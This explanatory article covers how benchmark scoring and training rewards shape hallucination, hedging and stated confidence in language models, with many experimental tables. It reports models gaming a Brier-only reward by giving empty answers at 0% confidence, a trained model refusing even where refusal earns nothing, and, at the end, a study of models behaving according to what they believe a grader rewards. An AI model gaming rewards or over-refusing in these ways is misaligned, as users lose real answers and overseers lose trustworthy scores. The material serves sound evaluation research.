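| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
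|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Answer only when 90% sure | 45% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that always answers scores 15 points higher than the selective one, even though it makes eight times as many errors.

Two OpenAI models show the same reversal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The percentages come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the argument.

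| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers earn credit | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers earn credit | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt explained the scoring, GPT-5-mini also guessed and scored slightly higher than o4-mini.

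Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a grader model marks replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a useful-looking answer that contains a falsehood. This is an inference from the rubric, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how the grader marks such replies.

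Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do give credit for uncertainty. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "unknown" is the correct answer to many questions. But in September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reported that four widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still gave no reward for abstaining.

### Printing a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to every question in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test carries little weight against all the others. Their sample instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and goes on to state the points, including the penalty of t/(1 − t) that makes t the break-even confidence. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.)

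If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that rarely answers does best when the penalty is harsh, and one that often answers does best when it is mild. Developers can then argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty in the question settles this dispute, because one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a safety check. For the check, the model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

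| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty of 1 | Rule printed, no penalty | Rule printed, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

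Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the model could see the rule. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the penalty. The third column is weaker evidence for printing the rule, because the check was different there. Abstaining could not earn any points, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

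Stating the penalty in the question helped the models adapt. With a penalty of 1 and without the check, it raised their scores by 3 to 20 points.

### Objections

Models can't reach 100% accuracy because some questions have no available answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, makes this point in reply to people who expect hallucinations to disappear as models become more accurate. However, a more accurate model does face fewer questions on which guessing and abstaining lead to different scores.

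A more serious objection is that models may ignore the printed rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions and recorded no abstentions. But on harder science questions, GPT-4o abstained about 21% of the time when the penalty was 100. Kalai and colleagues can answer that a penalty changes which model scores highest even if no model changes its answers in response, as the second column of the table shows.

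This reply doesn't cover training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the proposed sentence in its prompt. They picked a new target at random for each question and applied the matching penalty. The model learned to refuse more, but its refusals hardly depended on the target. It refused too often even at a target of zero, where refusing never improves the expected score. These runs were preliminary, and larger models may learn the rule. Rewarding the model for a well-calibrated stated probability worked better.

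Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target. A model could behave perfectly when the prompt states the scoring rules and still guess when someone asks an ordinary question, so a developer also needs a test that penalizes wrong answers without saying so in the prompt. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for "probably 1931, but check". A rubric that gives partial credit for such wording needs its own analysis.

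### Benchmarks that deduct points for errors

The best-documented recent benchmark that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, and told them to answer only if they were confident. The index is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

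so the break-even confidence is 50%. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. Only three models scored above zero. The next table shows four models, with the share of wrong answers and the last three models' index scores calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | about −6 |
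| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the most right answers but scored below Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had fewer than half as many right answers and abstained far more often. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that no model came close to doing so, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

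The same index becomes a weaker test of restraint as models become more accurate. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record on the test with 57% right, according to the website Live in the Future. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. A model with that accuracy that never abstained would still score 57 − 43 = 14, well above Claude 4.1 Opus's winning score. Someone choosing a model for its restraint should look at wrong answers and abstentions separately.

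Other developers have adopted similar scoring. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. These benchmarks change which models look best. It is harder to tell whether they have made developers train more cautious models, because accuracy and training methods have changed at the same time.

### A rubric that gives credit for hedging

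Suppose a developer wants to encourage honest wording and writes the following rubric, which is invented for this example.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 1 | 0 |
| Hedged wording | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A rubric might give a confident answer 1 point if it's right and 0 if it's wrong, and a hedged answer 0.8 if it's right and 0.2 if it's wrong. This looks reasonable, since hedging loses a little when the answer is right and gains a little when it's wrong. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p with confident wording and 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p with hedged wording. Hedging therefore gives a higher expected score only when p is below 0.5.

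| Chance of being right | Expected score, confident wording | Expected score, hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A model that maximizes its score will sound equally sure whether its probability is 55% or 95%, and equally doubtful whether it is 45% or 5%, so its wording shows only whether the probability is above or below 50%. A user who reads a confident answer as "about 95% likely" could be badly misled, even though the model did what the rubric rewards.

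The cutoff depends on two numbers. Let a be the deduction for hedging a right answer and b the credit for hedging a wrong one, both 0.2 here. Hedging pays when

p < b / (a + b).

To put the cutoff at 90%, b has to be nine times a, for example b = 0.18 and a = 0.02. Adding more grades of wording, each with its own credits, creates more cutoffs. With enough cutoffs, the rubric becomes a scoring rule for probabilities, and asking for a number is then simpler.

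If a is zero, hedging never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so the best policy is to hedge every answer. A rubric line such as "award a point for acknowledging limitations" has this effect if the rubric deducts nothing for a needless caveat. If b is zero, the best policy is never to hedge.

### How graders treat hedged answers

These calculations assume that the grader applies the rubric as written. Several experiments suggest that graders also mark answers down for sounding unsure.

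Many developers train with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues attached random confidence scores to two copies of each answer, from 0 to 3 on one and from 7 to 10 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, even when the test labeled the answer as worse. Ordinary training with such a reward model made stated confidence less well calibrated. Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered calibration error by about 6 points compared with the ordinary method, without reducing accuracy.

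Phrases of certainty and doubt can also affect scores. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases of certainty 0.82, and statements with phrases of doubt −1.86. Plain statements scored highest, so the model did not simply reward certainty. The human choices used to train such models were also biased against phrases of doubt, but not toward phrases of certainty. This human evidence is weaker because the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways.

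*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) varied the wording of answers while keeping their correctness fixed. Its test, EMBER, added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had already marked right or wrong. Five grader models then marked each version with access to the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 answers, originally written by GPT-4, that each grader marked as right.

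| Grader | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Four of the five graders marked hedged answers down, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, marked them up slightly. Some of the added hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a grader might reasonably have read those as refusals.

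The bias can also change which model wins. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons against the weaker one when neither hedged, and 22.8% when only the stronger one hedged.

Hedging barely affected human graders. On 100 of the same questions, their marks were correct for 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. They also had the reference answer, so they didn't need to use the wording as a clue. People choosing between two answers without a reference may well take a hedge as a sign of error, which would reconcile this result with the bias in the preference data.

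GPT-4o's error rates would badly distort the invented rubric. On average, a right answer would score 0.93 with plain wording and 0.64 with a hedge, while a wrong answer would score 0.18 with plain wording and 0.27 with a hedge. Hedging would then raise the expected score only when confidence was below about 24%, instead of 50%. If GPT-4o had treated hedged answers like plain ones and made only its usual errors, the cutoff would have been about 43%, so most of the shift comes from its bias against hedging. A developer who wrote this rubric to encourage honest doubt would train the model to sound sure of answers that are probably wrong.

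All of these graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how graders behave in late 2026. The differences between Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o also show that a stronger grader isn't always fairer, so each grader needs its own test.

### Needless hedging

Too much caution is harder to recognize in a score, because an abstention may or may not be justified. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* treats these abstentions as a loss of usefulness, but the rates don't show how many of the declined questions the models could have answered correctly.

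On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini attempted another 61.7% of the questions when the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, and the share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, which suggests that most of its earlier caution was justified. Similar instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more in the 2026 experiment, from 37% to 46%.

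The clearest example of caution caused by the scoring itself comes from the Qwen3 model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained with printed targets. Its training rewarded abstaining, and it kept refusing even when refusals could not earn anything. Based on the arithmetic above, a rubric line that rewards caveats would probably have the same effect in training, which is reason enough to check for it.

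### Scoring the confidence itself

A developer who wants to know the model's actual probability can ask for a number and score that. The Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, does this by averaging the answer-or-abstain payoffs over every possible target. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, assume that someone uses the stated confidence s to answer whenever the target t is at or below s. A right answer earns 1 at each of those targets and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Adding these up from 0 to s gives

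score = s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

If a model reports probability s and its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s = p, so an honest report gives the highest expected score.

The quadratic rule also averages over all targets, but with payoffs of 1 − t and −t. BAS divides those payoffs by 1 − t, which gives much more weight to high targets, where a mistake is most harmful. The next table shows the result.

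| Stated confidence | BAS if right | BAS if wrong | Expected BAS when the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.81 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.07 |

The penalty for overstating an 80% chance by ten percentage points is about twice the penalty for understating it by the same amount. This suits medical or legal uses, where a confident error can do serious harm, much better than it suits a brainstorming tool.

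All twelve models tested had negative scores on SimpleQA. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the problems right and scored −5.06, roughly what it would have scored by giving 99.9% confidence for every answer. GPT-oss got 75.0% right and scored 0.57.

The penalty has no limit, so a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average infinitely bad. Anyone using BAS therefore has to cap confidence slightly below 100%. A wrong answer at the cap scores −3.6 if the cap is 99% and −5.9 if it is 99.9%. Some models state 100% on most questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's experiments, and their ranking could depend largely on the cap. The quadratic rule avoids this problem but penalizes extreme overconfidence less.

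Kalai and colleagues give another example of how calibration error can mislead. A model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. It would score 0 on BAS, the same as a model that abstained on every question.

### Writing the rubric and checking it

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm it does. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, it should lose 3 points for every point a right answer earns. The question should state the penalty if the test is meant to show whether the model can adjust to it. If the test is meant to show what ordinary users will get, the penalty should still apply, but the question shouldn't mention it.

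A rubric should grade correctness and confidence separately. One of Leng and colleagues' methods removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, then uses the confidence in a separate step. A developer can do something similar when confidence is expressed in words, by having one model extract the bare answer and another compare it with the reference.

The rubric should also define abstention and how precise an answer has to be, with examples. AA-Omniscience counts a reply as unattempted only if it gives no answer, so "I'm not sure, but 28" is an attempt. It gives zero to an answer that is correct but too vague, the same as for abstaining, so a model could learn to avoid penalties by being vague.

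A rubric's designer can test it before use by calculating the expected score for each kind of reply at several levels of confidence, as in the tables above, and then scoring a few artificial policies, such as always answering, always abstaining and hedging every answer. If one of these policies scores higher than a model that behaves as intended, the rubric's point values need to change.

Rubric writers should also test the grader. They can write plain, hedged and emphatic versions of a few hundred answers whose correctness is known, then compare the marks for each version, keeping right and wrong answers separate. With 200 right answers, if 8% of the marks change between two versions, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so a bias as large as GPT-4o's 19 points would be obvious. They should repeat the test whenever the grader model or its instructions change.

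After training a model on the rubric, rubric writers can ask it for its best guess, with no penalty for being wrong, on the questions where it hedged or abstained. The rubric rewards caution too much if most of these guesses are right, but the caution is worth keeping if about one in eleven is right, as with GPT-5-mini.

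## Choosing a training reward and describing it to the model

A developer training a model to state its confidence has to choose a training reward and decide whether to tell the model about it. The reward description is what the model reads or believes about what earns a high reward, and is separate from the reward itself.

A training reward can change a model's stated confidence even if nobody describes the reward to the model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They did not mention scoring in the prompt. The model's calibration error was 0.03 when the reward penalized inaccurate confidence, compared with 0.37 when the model was trained only to give right answers. Researchers know much less about how describing the reward to a model affects its stated confidence.

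### Three rewards for the same answer

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. It averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)², by the same algebra that makes the quadratic rule proper. The expected rewards are then:

- right-or-wrong reward: p
- Brier-only reward, which is minus the Brier loss: −p(1 − p) − (q − p)²
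- combined reward, which subtracts the Brier loss from the right-or-wrong reward: p² − (q − p)²

The right-or-wrong reward doesn't contain q, so the model gets the same reward whether it states 10% or 100%. The other two are highest when q equals p. The next table shows the average value of each reward for an honest report.

| Chance that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier-only reward | Combined reward |
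|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Brier-only reward gives the same score to an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, as to one that is certain to be right, stated at 100%. A model whose best answer has an 80% chance of being right would therefore score higher by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence in it. Under the combined reward, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right scores p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected score.

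Developers can check other rewards for this flaw with a simple test. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model expects W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and the slope of W is

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)].

The part in square brackets is zero for any smooth proper rule, because a small change in an honest report can't change its expected score. A higher chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The difference f − g is 2q for the combined reward, which is never negative. For the Brier-only reward it is 2q − 1, which is negative when q is below 50%. Damani and colleagues proved a version of this result for rewards that add a fixed bonus for being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions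 in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* extends it to amounts that vary with stated confidence.

The combined reward has the drawback of putting less pressure on the model to solve questions it usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to the expected combined reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected combined reward.

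### When a wrong answer pays

Models can exploit a Brier-only reward. Damani and colleagues started with a model they had trained to give right answers, which got 63.0% right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They then trained it further with the Brier-only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its calibration error was also zero, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have missed the failure.

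Adding a reward for right answers doesn't help if the confidence term is too large. The 2026 comparison of reward functions used several mixtures of the two to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
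| Right-or-wrong minus the Brier loss | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Right-or-wrong minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Right-or-wrong plus the logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier-only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the Brier loss changes the honest model's expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p, its chance of being right, is below 50%. At 40%, its expected reward is −0.08 for giving its best answer and zero for giving a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0%. With the logarithmic score, giving its best answer has a positive expected reward only when p is above about 65%. Doubling the Brier loss reduced the model's right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, which fits this arithmetic.

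Some of these models wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which looks much like honest abstention. The comparison counts this as a wrong answer, but a developer might welcome it. If the Brier loss has a weight of k, and k is at least 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 1 − 1/k. The abstention threshold is therefore 50% for a weight of 2 and 75% for a weight of 4. A developer who picks the weight for some other reason may set this threshold without noticing. An invented answer stated at 0% also earns the same reward as "Unknown".

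A flawed reward may look fine on one dataset and fail on another. With twice the Brier loss, the same model lost almost no accuracy on the BigMath set of mathematics problems but got practically nothing right on the DeepMath set. The logarithmic version has also given mixed results. Damani and colleagues found that their larger model scored only about three points lower on HotpotQA with it than with the combined reward. But their test supplied all the relevant paragraphs, so it would not have shown the model giving up on questions with missing evidence. In a simpler task, where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and guessed the next one, logarithmic training reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 34.4% under the combined reward.

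Developers can make the logarithmic score safer by giving it a small weight. In the 2026 comparison, the model trained with a weight of about 0.19 was about as accurate on all four datasets as the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

### Paying for right answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call training with the combined reward "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR). They trained one copy of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs, and another third lacked both.

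| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Mathematics: right | Mathematics: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It worked about as well on OLMo 2, a model from a different family, where calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38. The improvement was smaller for Qwen3 8B (0.23 instead of 0.36). Both models' accuracy was within a point of their accuracy under right-or-wrong training.

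The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was extremely overconfident, but the reward did not directly favor high numbers, because the model never stated a confidence during training. When researchers asked for one afterward, it gave between 85% and 100% on almost every question, and its confidence separated right HotpotQA answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 during this training because accuracy rose toward the model's inflated confidence.

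Rewarding abstention was a poor substitute for scoring the reported probability. Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.31, measured with a prompt that told it never to abstain. This reward has a single threshold, so it distinguishes only whether the model's chance of being right is above or below 50%.

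Wu and colleagues had tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on printed confidence targets. They derived the combined reward by rescaling the payoffs for answering or abstaining to lie between −1 and 1, then averaging them over every threshold. The same averaging produces the quadratic rule.

They trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its calibration error, on a smoothed version of the usual measure, was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training. AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.5%, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few problems. The user can choose a threshold, and software withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below it. The threshold doesn't have to be in the prompt, which avoids the problem Wu and colleagues had when they put it there.

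The models became more honest as they learned from outcomes. In the Pittsburgh experiments, students who saw their chances of winning after each round also learned from outcomes, but they misreported more as the rounds went on. One likely reason for the difference is that the students saw only a few outcomes and drew their own conclusions, while the training algorithm adjusts a model toward whatever scored higher over tens of thousands of questions. The students were also reporting a probability they had just read, whereas the models had to learn how often they were right.

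### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Developers can also prevent deliberately wrong answers by rewarding only the part of the reply that states the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions. They treated each answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10, using the logarithmic score with a cap on the penalty. Since the reward was not applied to the answers, training did not encourage the model to make them worse.

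Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did something similar without reinforcement learning. Just before a model states its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. If πᵢ is the probability of writing i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quantity to minimize is

loss = Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)².

If the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "60%", the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675. On average, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. Each question provides information about every number on the scale, which may be why ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions and about four minutes of training.

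| Method and model | Training questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.10 | 31.6% | 30.4% |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.42 | 29.0% | 28.6% |

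A reward that scores only the confidence can still change the answers, because the same network produces both. Rewarding Doubt kept accuracy steady, but ConfTuner lowered it slightly in all three models. Qwen2.5 also remained badly overconfident after ConfTuner training, although the loss was the same, so training can fall short of calibrated confidence even when a proper scoring rule makes that the target.

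Damani and colleagues compared this approach with the combined reward. Starting with the model they had trained for right answers, they applied the Brier-only reward just to its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and calibration error 0.08, close to the results from the combined reward. A developer who already has an accurate model could reasonably train only those parts of its output.

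### Results on new tasks

A model might learn how often it is right on one kind of question without learning anything useful about others, so the next table shows results on question sets that the models had not seen in training. "Without" means the original model, except for the combined reward on Qwen2.5, where it means a model trained only for right answers. The ConfTuner figures are averages of the published results for four sets.

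| Training | New questions | Calibration error without | Calibration error with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | Six sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Combined reward on mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Five sets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Combined reward on mathematics, Qwen3 4B | SimpleQA | 0.82 | 0.46 | 6.2% | 5.8% |
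| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | Medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | Common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | Four sets | 0.23 | 0.13 | 65.6% | 63.6% |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | Four sets | 0.38 | 0.21 | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | Four sets | 0.31 | 0.25 | 63.7% | 63.0% |

Calibration usually carried over to new tasks, but only in part. An average error above 20 percentage points is still too large for many uses, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge of their own results. On new tasks, their model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

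On SimpleQA, the calibration error of Wu and colleagues' model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.45) but was well above GPT-5's (0.10), though they describe its calibration as comparable to that of much larger systems. The small model got about 6% of the questions right, and its calibration error suggests that its average stated confidence was around 50%. Training did improve how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70.

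Rewarding Doubt shows the same pattern on common-sense questions, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 but calibration error didn't improve. In such cases, a developer may be able to correct the overall level of confidence with a small sample of graded answers from the new task.

Accuracy fell more on some tasks than the averages show. ConfTuner lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points in all three models on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several implicit steps. Damani and colleagues also showed their mathematics model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before training it with the combined reward. This version was better calibrated, but its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt line telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

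The training questions also affect calibration. Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.04 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.23 when they trained it on school mathematics. The 2026 comparison provides little evidence on this because its main results come from the datasets it used for training. The models trained in these studies have at most 9 billion parameters, and the results may be different for the largest systems.

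### Rewards that favor caution or boldness

The combined reward penalizes overstating confidence by ten points exactly as much as understating it by ten. Other proper rules penalize one of these errors more than the other. The 2026 comparison orders eight rewards from those lenient toward overconfidence to those lenient toward underconfidence. The right-or-wrong reward is at the overconfident end, and the combined reward is in between. The reward at the cautious end has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score from the previous section.

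The trained models mostly followed this order and were less overconfident toward its cautious end. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where it often failed to use the required answer format.

The cautious reward unexpectedly lowered accuracy on DeepMath. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with it got 33%, 23% and 29% of the easy, medium and hard questions right, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the right-or-wrong reward. The cautious reward passes the test described above, so the model had no incentive to answer wrongly, but it had little incentive to improve on questions it found difficult. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.016 to the expected reward, about half of what it adds under the combined reward. This may explain the lower accuracy, but the comparison did not test this, and the cautious reward did little harm on the other three datasets.

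### What telling the model adds

To isolate the effect of describing the reward, researchers would have to change what they tell the model about the reward while keeping the reward the same. None of the training experiments above did this.

Damani and colleagues came closest by testing each trained model with and without an instruction to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The table gives calibration error on HotpotQA.

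| Training reward | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Changing the reward lowered the error by about 0.3, while the instruction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. Instructions are a weak substitute for a good reward, at least in this model. But the instruction told the model how to think about its answer and didn't mention any reward, so the experiment didn't test the effect of describing one.

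When Wu and colleagues printed confidence targets in the training prompt, the model's refusals hardly depended on the target. The reason is unclear because they changed the description and the reward together. The model may have ignored the description, or the reward may have been too erratic to learn from. A wrong answer lost 1 point at a target of 50% and 99 points at 99%. They drew the targets uniformly from 0 to 100%, which makes the average penalty for a wrong answer infinite. A few questions with targets near 100% could therefore have dominated the training, which would also explain why the model refused too often. The version that worked printed no target, but it also used payoffs between −1 and 1.

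Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept their prompt neutral because they had noticed that giving the model a role, such as expert, changed its stated confidence. Their prompt explained what the numbers from 0 to 10 meant, but not how the reward worked.

### What a model believes about its grader

Models can also form beliefs about a grader during training, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs change a model's behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it thinks the grader rewards. This is hard to detect in ordinary use because a reward-seeking model and a model trying to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior.

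Højmark and colleagues therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership preferred. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these were swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

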